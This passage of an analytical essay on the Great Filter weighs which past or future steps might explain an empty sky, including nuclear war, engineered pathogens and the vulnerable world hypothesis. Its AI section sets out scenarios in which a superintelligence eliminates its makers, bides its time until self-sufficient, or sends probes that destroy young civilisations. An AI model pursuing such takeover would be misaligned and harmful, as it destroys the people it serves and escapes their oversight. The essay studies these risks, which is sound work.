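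The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues take the number of hard steps from Earth's history. They estimate how often loud civilisations appear by treating today as a typical date for one to begin, and they infer how fast these civilisations expand from the fact that we see none. We should see huge altered regions in the sky if loud civilisations spread slowly. If they spread at more than about half the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, so they already control most of the places from which we could have seen them. Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud civilisations now hold 40% to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

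On these figures, the whole filter is much weaker than one in $10^{22}$. One loud civilisation per million galaxies, with the model's average of 100 million stars per galaxy, is one per $10^{14}$ stars. Moving the cut-off for the hopeful future from $10^{-22}$ to $10^{-14}$ changes the ratio in the earlier calculation only slightly, from 21:18 to 29:26.

The model also implies that the better our chance of expanding, the fewer neighbours we should expect. Suppose one quiet civilisation in $R$ becomes loud. The model estimates how often loud ones appear, so a higher $R$ means more quiet ones. $R$ must be above about 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, $R$ must be above ten million, assuming that civilisations last a million years. Someone who expects radio astronomers to find one soon should therefore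 think our own chance of expanding is tiny. When one of the researchers asked people on Twitter about humanity's chances, the median answer corresponded to an $R$ of about 2.5. Anyone who agrees should expect that our galaxy has never held another civilisation.

None of this establishes what $R$ is, so humanity's early date does not locate the filter. The date might not need a deadline to explain it if planets around small stars are uninhabitable, perhaps because flares strip away their atmospheres. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list this as a prediction of their model. Hanson and colleagues reply that this view assumes life can follow only a path like Earth's, whereas ocean worlds, for instance, would escape most of these problems. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the main reason for thinking we are early disappears. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet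 Expansion Filter* (2026) questions another assumption, that expansion would be visible, since machines might spread without leaving much trace.

### What life on other planets would show

Life arising on Earth does not show that it arises easily. Observers will always find that life began on their own planet, whether that happens on most planets or on one in a million billion. Mars is a fairer test because we would be here whether or not it had ever held life, which is why Bostrom cares so much about what probes find there. He argues that if life started independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life would then be a poor candidate for the filter, and the improbable step would have to come later.

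The more complex the life the probes found, the worse the news would be. Bacteria would rule out only the earliest candidates for the filter. Something like a trilobite would also rule out the steps to complex cells and multicellular bodies, and a vertebrate fossil would leave very few past steps that could be the filter. Bostrom says such a fossil would be by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page, although most readers would be thrilled.

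The earlier calculation roughly shows how much each discovery would matter. Each discovery limits how strong the past filter could be, which removes powers of ten from the bottom of the range. The table shows how many of the remaining powers are consistent with the silence in each future.

| Strongest past filter still possible | Powers that fit if nearly all civilisations expand | Powers that fit if one in a thousand expands | Odds in favour of the grim future |
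|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-40}$ | 18 | 21 | 1.2 to 1 |
| $10^{-30}$ | 8 | 11 | 1.4 to 1 |
| $10^{-25}$ | 3 | 6 | 2 to 1 |
| $10^{-23}$ | 1 | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0 | 1 | hopeful future ruled out |

Finding life on Mars would not be enough to show which row of the table we are in. Someone who thinks the origin of life could be a search through $10^{285}$ possibilities, and the later steps fairly easy, would have to move a long way down the table, but someone who thinks cells with nuclei are the very improbable step would hardly move. Carter's paper describes a view of the second kind, in which simple life arises easily and one or more hard steps follow before intelligence.

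A Martian microbe would also have to be unrelated to us. Rocks could have carried life from one planet to the other, and Hanson notes that we would then know little more than before. Even a separate origin would be weaker evidence if early Earth and early Mars had shared some unusual environment that made it easy for life to start. The possible biosignature reported from Mars in 2025 would therefore be bad news only if it came from life that originated separately from ours.

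A barren Mars would be only mildly good news. If life begins on half of all planets like Mars, there is a 50% chance that Mars would be lifeless, and if life almost never begins, that outcome is nearly certain. Finding no life would therefore favour the second view by only two to one, whereas finding life that began there independently would nearly rule that view out.

Planets around other stars could provide a larger sample. Mills and colleagues propose looking at the atmospheres of Earth-like planets of different ages. If the origin of life is a hard step, almost none should show signs of life. If producing oxygen is the hard step, many should resemble the early Earth and very few the modern one. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on planets that are old enough. Wilman and colleagues describe another possible past filter, the "Gaian bottleneck", in which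 life starts easily but planets soon become uninhabitable unless life takes hold quickly and helps regulate the climate. If so, astronomers should find inhabited planets and hostile ones, but few that are habitable and empty. Extinct microbes on Mars would fit this well, because they would show that life had started easily there and then failed at a step Earth has already passed.

Researchers disagree about what finding another civilisation would mean. Hanson thinks a radio signal would be bad news, and worse the nearer its source, because it would show that many others had reached our stage and none had gone on to spread visibly through space. Wilman and colleagues argue that if signs of technology were as common as signs of life, the filter would be in our past and the civilisations that had lasted would give us reason for hope.

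Both can be right, because they consider different discoveries. Finding a transmitter like ours would show only that others had reached our stage. A civilisation millions of years old would show that long-term survival is possible, even if expansion is not. The remaining filter would then have to be something that keeps civilisations small without destroying them. Planets with plenty of life and no sign of technology would be harder to interpret. Wilman and colleagues count them as evidence of a future filter, but intelligence might be hard to evolve, or civilisations might be too faint to detect.

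### Whether our own existence is evidence

Bostrom ignored life on Earth because any observer would have seen the same thing, but not everyone agrees that this makes it worthless as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and two people are created if it lands heads but only one if it lands tails. Under SIA, someone who knows this and finds that they exist should think heads twice as likely as tails. Many people think this is wrong and that the odds should stay even.

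The researcher Katja Grace used SIA to argue that most of the filter is probably ahead of us. In her example there are three possible worlds, each with three planets, and life can pass through three stages, of which ours is the middle one. Exactly one planet reaches the last stage in every world, because we see nobody out there but have no reason to think success impossible. The worlds differ only in where the other two planets fail:

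| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching the first stage | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching the last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The three worlds begin equally likely. If each planet at each stage counts as one observer, SIA weights the worlds by their total number of observers, which gives odds of 3 to 5 to 7. We also know we are at the middle stage, which has one observer in the first world, one in the second and three in the third, so the odds become 1 to 1 to 3. The chance that the filter is ahead rises from one in three to three in five. With a realistic number of planets, an enormous number would replace the 3, and a late filter would be almost certain.

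The main rival to SIA is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says that one should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen class. Under SSA, our evidence supports a world more strongly when a larger share of that class is in our position, regardless of how many observers the world contains. The result therefore depends on whom the class includes. If it contains only civilisations at our stage, everyone in it is in our position in all three worlds, so the chance of a future filter stays at one in three. If it contains every observer in the example, the shares at our stage are 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7, which raises the chance to about 45%.

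But a civilisation that fills a galaxy should contain far more observers than one confined to a planet. If the last stage has a thousand observers for each one at the earlier stages, the shares become 1 in 1,002, 1 in 1,004 and 3 in 1,006. These are almost exactly in the ratio 1 to 1 to 3, so the chance of a future filter returns to three in five. Rejecting SIA therefore avoids Grace's conclusion only if we also exclude our possible descendants from the reference class.

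SIA has a much larger effect on the calculation that gave 21 to 18. It weights each strength of the past filter by the number of civilisations at our stage, so the weakest past filter that still fits the silence gets nearly all the weight. In the hopeful future, that filter is $10^{-22}$, or about one civilisation among the stars we can see. In the grim future it is $10^{-19}$, or about a thousand, so the ratio becomes roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour of the grim future. Hanson and colleagues note the same effect in their model, where SIA weights each value of $R$ in proportion to $R$.

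Even without SIA, the original ratio assumes that observers would exist somewhere even if the past filter were very strong. A past filter of $10^{-40}$ would need about $10^{40}$ stars to produce one civilisation, and we can see only $10^{22}$. Our existence would then be unsurprising only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe, and Bostrom points out that it may be infinite. If the stars we can see were the only ones, we would probably not exist under the strongest past filters, and the ratio would rise to around nine to one in favour of the grim future.

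Some people reply to Grace by rejecting SIA because of its other implications. If two theories of physics fit every experiment equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many people in our situation, SIA makes that theory a trillion times more likely before any further test. It would take extraordinary evidence to overcome such a lead. Those who accept SIA can answer that it avoids another uncomfortable result, the doomsday argument, in which the number of people born so far is evidence that not many more will follow. Both accepting and rejecting SIA have strange consequences, so it would be rash to be certain of either. Someone who gave SIA a one in ten chance of being correct, and otherwise kept the ratio of 21 to 18, would put the probability of the grim future at about 58%.

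The argument is also weaker evidence of future disaster than it seems. SIA favours worlds where many civilisations reach our stage, whatever happens to them afterwards. If interstellar travel is impossible and civilisations live long, contented lives at home, there are just as many observers like us as if they all destroyed themselves. SIA raises the probability of both explanations by the same factor, so it gives no reason to favour one over the other.

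SIA even raises the probability that there is no filter. If civilisations are common but hide, or expand without leaving visible traces, and they leave young planets alone, then there could be far more than a thousand at our stage among the stars we can see. SIA would multiply the probability of this scenario by a correspondingly larger factor. Someone who trusts SIA enough to expect a filter ahead should therefore also become much less sure that the sky is really empty.

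## Testing whether a technology could be the filter

Someone who suspects that part of the filter lies ahead still has to say what it could be. The case for withholding research works only if that part is a technology, and one that kills so reliably that many dangers people rightly fear would not qualify.

### Four tests

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which Wilman and colleagues quote, is that humanity has a one in six chance of destruction within the next century. If every civilisation faced that risk once, five out of six would survive and could go on to fill the galaxy. A filter has to be far more reliable than that. The conditions that Bostrom sets, together with what he and Hanson write about recovery and timing, amount to four tests:

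1. Nearly every civilisation discovers the technology.
2. The discovery nearly always ends the civilisation.
3. The end comes before the civilisation has spread to other worlds.
4. Nothing recovers, even over millions of years.

The timing test comes from Hanson, who notes that to be the filter, a devastating war would probably have to happen before a civilisation dispersed across its solar system, unless the weapons could destroy its sun. On recovery, Bostrom points out that a civilisation on a much older planet could have collapsed a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

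A candidate has to pass all four tests for nearly every civilisation. Suppose a technology passes each test for 99.9% of civilisations. The exceptions add up to about 0.4%, so one civilisation in 250 gets through. Even though it stops the other 249, the technology would account for only 2.4 of the 22 powers of ten in Hanson's filter. For it to account for six, the exceptions across all four tests could total no more than one civilisation in a million. Hanson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids a fate like nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even then, he adds, most of the filter would need another explanation.

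In *Fermi and Lotka*, Peacock (2018) doubts that any single danger is reliable enough to be the filter. He knows of no physical or biological basis for one that would be almost 100% lethal, at the same stage, on virtually every habitable planet. He does not rule out dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and Bostrom expects that some exist, because people identified many of the known ones only in recent decades.

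The recovery test applies to the planet as well as the species. If the past steps were fairly easy, another intelligent species might evolve after we had gone. If that took 100 million years, Earth's remaining billion habitable years would allow about ten more chances. Earth would then be roughly ten times as likely to produce a species that gets through, so a technology that killed only the species that invented it would be weaker as a filter by about a factor of ten.

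### Asteroids, nuclear war and pathogens

Asteroids, though not a technology, show why a danger that strikes at random makes a poor filter. According to Wilman and colleagues, an object about ten kilometres across, the size that probably killed the dinosaurs, hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years. If a civilisation needed 10,000 years to get from our stage to other stars, its chance of being hit in that time would be about one in 10,000. If it needed a million years, 99% of civilisations would still escape. Objects one kilometre across hit Earth about every 100,000 years. One of these might kill a quarter of the world's population, but it is unclear whether it would stop technological development for long.

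The danger also varies between planetary systems. Simulations suggest that an asteroid belt forms only if a system has two giant planets in suitable places, and some systems may have no belt. Exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts, which are intense beams of radiation, are dangerous from much further away, and a burst can be lethal at thousands of light-years. But Wilman and colleagues estimate that such catastrophes strike Earth only about once in a billion years. At that rate, a civilisation that needs a million years to spread has about a one in a thousand chance of being struck in that time. These events could have held life back in the distant past, when bursts were more common.

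Nuclear war does better on some of the tests. Atomic nuclei behave the same way everywhere, so most technological civilisations will probably learn that nuclear weapons are possible. If a civilisation had a 1% chance of all-out nuclear war each year, its chance of avoiding one for a thousand years would be about 4 in 100,000. Nearly all civilisations may therefore have at least one nuclear war before they reach the stars.

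It is much harder to see why the war would nearly always end a civilisation for good. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes nuclear war only if stockpiles are much larger than today's, perhaps after future arms races. Survivors of a smaller war might rebuild, and if they managed it nine times out of ten, a civilisation would get ten attempts on average. Hanson considers a collapse so severe that nothing survives that could start again, but he suggests investigating this possibility and doesn't claim we should expect it.

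The best argument that engineered pathogens could be the filter is about timing. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), Cooper argues that every civilisation that becomes space-faring will almost immediately reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, using the same computers that help it build rockets, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. If Cooper is right, the danger arrives at about the same time as the first spacecraft and long before any self-sufficient settlement on another planet. This would be true of nearly every civilisation, because computers make both technologies possible.

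The argument is weaker on lethality and recovery. A pathogen that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people, along with libraries and machines. To act as a filter, it would have to reach practically everyone, including people who had prepared for it, because a civilisation with one working refuge could start again. Hanson suggests that if our prospects look bleak, we should give much higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2, the sealed habitat in Arizona, which might allow some people to survive a great disaster.

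A pathogen would also have to strike before the civilisation had successors immune to it. A civilisation that had already built machines able to maintain and copy themselves could lose all its biological members and still spread through the galaxy. Hanson makes the same point about ecological disasters, which would need to happen before people could transcend their biology, for instance through machine intelligence.

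### AI and the machines it would leave behind

Artificial intelligence has become a popular candidate because it seems likely to arrive early. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) compares its progress with that of space travel. AI depends mainly on computation and data, and in theory it can improve itself with few physical constraints, whereas settling another planet requires a great deal of energy, better materials and ways to keep people alive in a harsh environment. Garrett thinks that artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. He expects other civilisations to develop the two technologies in the same order, and so to face dangerous AI while they still live on one planet.

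Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups might build it into weapons and defence systems, and decisions made at machine speed might turn a minor conflict into a nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and eliminate them. Garrett believes a civilisation on several planets would be safer, because if one settlement fell, the others could learn from its mistakes. That might help after a war, but distance would be poor protection from a superintelligence that could travel through space more easily than the settlers.

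Garrett concludes that technological civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years. He then uses the Drake equation, with optimistic values for everything except the lifetime. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1, and the factors for life, intelligence and technology also multiply to about 0.1. The galaxy therefore produces about 0.01 new civilisations a year, and

$$N \approx 0.01 \times L$$

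which gives one or two civilisations at any time. With so few, it would not be surprising that radio telescopes have found nobody.

But this does not explain why nobody has spread. A rate of 0.01 a year means one new civilisation every century, or ten million every billion years, in the Milky Way alone. AI would have to stop every one of them from expanding, and would also have to refrain from expanding itself. A superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist, and it might build von Neumann probes, collect the energy of stars and do everything else that Hanson expected of biological colonists. We could not tell the two apart from a distance. AI might therefore be an existential catastrophe for the species that built it without being a filter.

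Garrett recognises part of this problem. He writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to exploring space and could spread throughout the galaxy. Since astronomers see no sign of this, he infers that such civilisations are extremely rare or do not exist, and suggests that the calamity may destroy both the makers and their machines. But this explanation assumes that the filter lies at this stage. If civilisations like ours hardly ever arise, we would see no machine civilisations either. Wilman and colleagues find the implications of Garrett's scenario less clear-cut than he does, because whether superintelligent machines would endanger themselves as well as their makers is more speculative.

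*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) presents a strong version of the objection. The paper runs the Drake equation many times with different values and finds that artificial intelligence dominates the Milky Way in most simulations and the universe in virtually all of them. It concludes that we should see signs of intelligence all around us unless the Milky Way has no other intelligent life. The result depends on assumptions about how machines would behave, including that two artificial intelligences would merge if they met.

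Those who still think AI could be the filter must explain why the machines don't expand. One possible explanation is that the machines perish in the same disaster. This is plausible for Garrett's first route, since an AI that depends on human power stations and factories would not long outlast a nuclear war. It is less plausible for his second, because a superintelligence would have good reason to wait until it could look after itself before it killed anyone. For this explanation to work, the disaster would have to strike nearly every civilisation while its machines are powerful enough to destroy it but still unable to survive alone.

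Another possibility is that machines remain tools. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) argues that we do not see machines colonising the galaxy because they probably never become conscious and stop working after their makers die out. He treats the fact that we see none as evidence for this. But a machine does not have to be conscious to copy itself, any more than a bacterium does. A probe programmed to replicate could continue long after its makers had gone.

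Intelligent machines may see no point in expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses a 2026 article in which Popov argues that civilisations will become too complex for their members to manage and will rely on AI to make more rational decisions. If the urge to settle the galaxy comes mostly from prestige or romance, AI may suppress it. The paper accepts that prestige explains much of the human interest in space, but it rejects the idea that every AI would stay at home. A machine that wanted to preserve life or knowledge, or to reduce the risk of extinction, would have practical reasons to send out at least a few probes. These might be too quiet for us to notice, so a civilisation could pass the filter without our detecting it.

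Peacock argues that self-replicating probes would face many hazards, so spreading might be almost as hard for them as it is for living things. Hazards would slow them down, but their numbers can grow even if most copies fail. If each probe makes ten copies and eight fail, the number of probes still doubles with every generation. Losses would have to be above 90% to stop the spread.

Wilman and colleagues also discuss the "deadly probes" hypothesis, in which self-replicating machines patrol the galaxy and destroy young civilisations. Its advantage over the other versions is that one civilisation's machines could stop all the rest, so civilisations do not all have to make the same mistake. Hanson objects that probes sent to destroy other life would do even better if they also colonised the systems they visited, because they would gain more probes and deny resources to competitors. We would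 expect to see signs of that colonisation. If the hypothesis is true, withholding our own research would not protect us, because the dangerous technology belongs to someone else.

### Sotos's model of many capable actors

Most of these arguments depend on guesses about what a typical civilisation would do. The physician John Sotos instead asked how long a civilisation could last if many of its members were able to destroy it, a danger Cooper had earlier explored with a simulation. Sotos's model has only two parameters. $E$ is the number of people or groups able to use a civilisation-ending technology, and $P$ is the chance per year that a given one of them does so, by intent or by accident.

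The chance that one actor does nothing in a given year is $1-P$. If the actors behave independently, the chance that all of them do nothing is $(1-P)^E$. The chance that the civilisation survives $y$ such years is therefore

$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

When $P$ is small, this is almost exactly $e^{-EPy}$. Half of all civilisations have ended when $EPy$ reaches about 0.7, so the median survival time is about $0.7/(EP)$ years. The average is about $1/(EP)$ years.

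Suppose a million people could end civilisation, and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation would then last a thousand years on average, with a median of about 700. After 80 times the median, or about 56,000 years, roughly one civilisation in $10^{24}$ would be left. That is more than enough to account for Hanson's whole filter, and it requires only a very low level of malice or carelessness.

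The share of the filter that the model accounts for depends on how long a civilisation must wait to be safe. The table uses the same values of $E$ and $P$ and assumes that a civilisation is safe once it has spread widely enough.

| Years between the technology and escape | Civilisations that survive | Powers of ten supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 150 | 2.2 |
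| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.3 |
| 56,000 | about 1 in $10^{24}$ | 24 |

If settling other planets made civilisations safe within a thousand years, more than a third of them would survive, and the technology would hardly count as a filter. For the technology to account for 24 powers of ten of the filter, $E$ and $P$ would have to stay the same for about ten times as long as people have been writing.

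The yearly risk $EP$ probably would not stay the same, and small trends in it make an enormous difference. If it starts at one in a thousand and halves every century, about 87% of civilisations survive indefinitely. If it doubles every century, the median survival time falls to about 250 years, and only one civilisation in $10^{24}$ is left after about 860 years.

Sotos used data from PubMed, an index of biomedical publications, as a proxy for how many people might acquire the necessary skills. With values of $E$ based on these data, the model gives human civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries, even if $P$ is optimistically low. A median of 70 years, for example, corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1%.

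Publication data can roughly indicate how many people work in a field, but not how many could end civilisation. Some contributors to a paper may be unable to reproduce the work alone, and some people with the skill may never have published. The count also includes people who could end civilisation only if a technology capable of it existed and ordinary training were enough to use it. $P$ is even harder to estimate, because nobody has ever triggered such a disaster. The prediction of decades to centuries is therefore a warning about what would follow from certain values, not a forecast.

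### What the model assumes

The formula treats every actor's behaviour as independent, but people respond to the same wars, ideologies and economic crises. Suppose the average $P$ is still one in a billion, but all the danger falls in crisis years, which occur once in 10,000 years on average and raise $P$ to one in 100,000 for everyone. In a crisis year, an average of ten of a million actors would use the technology, and at least one almost certainly would. One use is enough to end the civilisation, so the others would not shorten its lifetime. The civilisation would last about 10,000 years on average, ten times as long as the formula gives.

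Sotos's formula also assumes that every use of the technology ends civilisation. If only one use in a hundred did, the median would rise from 700 to 70,000 years. There would be about one attack or accident every thousand years, and a civilisation would survive 99 of them on average before the fatal one. It would therefore have plenty of warning and reason to reduce $E$ or $P$. This makes a technology that often fails to end civilisation a poor filter, unless people are unable to act on the warnings.

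The endpoint in Sotos's model is also too mild for a filter. The model estimates $L$, the lifetime in the Drake equation, so a civilisation ends in the model when it stops sending detectable signals. But a civilisation that stops sending signals may recover and go on to fill the galaxy.

Suppose a civilisation needs 10,000 years to spread and has one chance in 22,000 of doing so before the technology brings it down. If one collapse in a hundred is permanent, it gets about a hundred attempts, which would take only about a million years even if each recovery took 10,000 years. Its overall chance rises to about one in 220, so recovery removes two of the 4.3 powers of ten that the model seemed to supply. The technology could supply nearly all of them only if it left no survivors, or none who could ever rebuild.

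### How variety weakens the filter

The model gives every actor the same $P$, but real people differ. For the same average $P$, differences between actors make a civilisation slightly less likely to survive. If two actors each have a 20% chance of triggering the disaster, the civilisation has a 64% chance of getting through the year. If one has a 10% chance and the other 30%, that falls to 63%. When $P$ is one in a billion, the effect is too small to matter. But the average may depend on very few people. If 999,999 actors would never use the technology and one has a one in a thousand chance of using it each year, the civilisation is in almost exactly as much danger as in Sotos's example, so we learn very little about $P$ from knowing that nearly everyone is harmless.

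Differences between civilisations have the opposite effect. Suppose that the yearly risk $EP$ is 0.0002 in half of all civilisations and 0.0018 in the other half, so the average is still 0.001. After 56,000 years, practically none of the more dangerous civilisations survive, but about one in 73,000 of the safer ones does. Overall, about one in 150,000 survives, instead of the one in $10^{24}$ that would survive if every civilisation faced the average risk. The ninefold difference in risk has reduced the filter from 24 powers of ten to about five.

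A smoother spread of $EP$ values weakens it further. If $EP$ follows an exponential distribution with the same average of 0.001, so that low values are the most common and higher ones steadily rarer, about one civilisation in 57 survives for 56,000 years. Civilisations with high $EP$ tend to die early, so the survivors are mostly low-risk ones.

In the simplest case, one civilisation in a thousand keeps $E$ at zero, perhaps because it never discovers the technology or controls access to it perfectly. At least one in a thousand then survives, however large $E$ and $P$ are elsewhere and however long we wait, so the technology can never supply more than three powers of ten. That leaves 19 of Hanson's 22 powers unexplained. For the technology to supply 20 of them, fewer than one civilisation in $10^{20}$ could be an exception, and it is hard to think of anything about societies that is so uniform.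 The other 999 civilisations in each thousand would still be at risk, however, and humanity could easily be one of them.

Peacock's own explanation has a similar weakness. He suggests that species face a long series of threats rather than a single great filter. He expects the number of survivors to follow a pattern that the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka found in 1926 by counting scientists' published papers. In that pattern, the share of authors with $n$ papers is roughly $0.6/n^2$, so about 60% have one paper and 15% have two. Peacock points to similar patterns in golf tournaments and aerial combat, and proposes that survival works the same way.

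If we apply the formula to threats, six species in 100,000 survive a hundred threats. A species would have to face about 77 billion threats for its chance of survival to fall to one in $10^{22}$. If each threat were instead an independent coin toss, 73 would be enough. Peacock's pattern would make advanced civilisations scarce, but survival declines far too slowly under it to explain an empty universe unless most of the filter is somewhere else.

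Variety within a civilisation can also help it survive, even though a few people who behave differently can destroy everyone else if they have dangerous weapons. Dougan's candidate for the filter is depopulation, which he thinks will affect any species that develops medicine, contraception and a comfortable way of life. In his model, humanity's birth rate falls to about 1.35 children per woman, and the population drops to ten million by about 2550 and 10,000 by about 3000. But this holds only if no group keeps having larger families. If ten million people did, and their numbers grew by half a per cent a year, there would be more than 100 million of them after five centuries.

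A technology could be the filter despite the variety among civilisations if cautious and reckless ones had the same reasons to use it. Hanson and Bostrom both mention physics experiments that might destroy the world. Suppose an experiment is an obvious next step in understanding matter, no theory available beforehand reveals the danger, and the first attempt destroys the planet. Peaceful civilisations would run it as readily as warlike ones, and nobody would be left to recover. Only civilisations that had already settled other worlds, or had never become curious about physics, would escape. Nobody has identified such an experiment. If there is one, the number of actors capable of running it would hardly matter, because the first team to do so would end its civilisation whether or not it had published anything.

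## Estimating what open publication adds to the danger

Open publication matters when the inventors of a dangerous technology survive their discovery and other people can then use it. Publication can raise $E$, the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, but it can also speed up work on a defence that lowers $E$. How much danger it adds depends on who learns what, how soon a defence arrives, and how long the secret would have lasted without publication.

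### A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Lord Rutherford, who had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, went for a walk, and on the way thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both difficult and expensive to produce. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb.

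Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret at all costs. But other physicists were bound to have the same idea, so he would have had to persuade the likeliest of them to stop publishing. If he refused to explain why, few would have listened. If he explained, he would have given the secret to the people best able to develop it and pass it on. (The real Szilard did ask colleagues to hold back work on fission, with partial success.)

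A government would face the same problem on a larger scale. If the United States had banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, it could not have justified the ban publicly without hinting at the secret. Physicists who had lost their jobs would have tried to guess what the danger was, and some would have guessed correctly. Some of them would have told colleagues to impress them, and someone who opposed the ban might have published the method. Careless employees would have leaked details, spies would have carried them abroad, and foreign scientists would have made the discovery independently. Bostrom concludes that the secret would have come out, probably sooner rather than later.

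A secret shared by many people is unlikely to last unless each of them is very reliable. Suppose 100 people know the secret and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that it lasts ten years is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If each has a one in a hundred chance of leaking it, the chance that it lasts falls to about 4 in 100,000. Neither figure includes the possibility that someone outside the group makes the same discovery.

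Controlling the materials would be no easier, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Even if the bombs ruined civilisation and the survivors forgot the method, their descendants would rediscover it when they resumed nuclear physics.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

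The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it says that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
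2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are involved.
3. *Diverse motivations.* The world contains a large number of actors with a wide range of human motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the First World War, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Second World War combined. World output fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

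This would be terrible, but it falls far short of extinction. About seven billion people would survive and could rebuild, so a black ball that meets Bostrom's threshold need not be part of the Great Filter. He set the threshold low because he wanted to know when a danger would justify drastic measures, and people might reasonably accept them to prevent disasters much smaller than extinction. He also defines an existential version of the hypothesis, in which the default result is an existential catastrophe.

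Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Publication matters more for some black balls than for others. It matters a great deal for easy nukes, which are dangerous because so many people could make them. Bostrom also imagines a technology that would let a superpower destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike without fear of retaliation. That danger would come from the incentives of a few powerful states, whose own scientists may not need published research to develop the technology.

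Secrecy might even make accidents more likely. In 1954 the United States secretly tested a new hydrogen bomb design. Its designers expected a yield of six megatons, and eight at most, because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute. The other contributed too, and the yield was fifteen megatons. Because of the secrecy, outside physicists had no chance to look for the mistake, though they might not have caught it.

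How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilisation also depends on how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such a team could make only one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Even if the number of capable teams were the same in both cases, a single attack would be enough to bring down civilisation only in the second.

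### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving towards anything like easy nukes. People often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, but Hanson has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who examined an index of weapon lethality that rises ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

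This is a good reason to doubt that $E$ has been rising steadily, but a weaker reason to rule out the sudden rise that Bostrom's thought experiment describes. In 1932, nobody could have predicted from past weapons whether an atomic bomb would need enriched uranium or just a battery.

Hanson also objects to Bostrom's argument for stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom says almost nothing about their downsides because he considers them already well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks to the distant future for unfamiliar benefits of governance should also look for unfamiliar harms. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and worries that we cannot easily weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less. The same problem arises with secrecy. A rule strict enough to contain easily made nuclear weapons would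 have stopped much harmless physics, and nobody in 1932 could have known whether it was needed.

### Whether a paper helps attackers or defenders more

Easy nukes are an extreme example of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, such as the fact that fission can produce a bomb. A capable team that knows this fact may be able to work out the rest, and even a demonstration that something is possible can encourage others to try.

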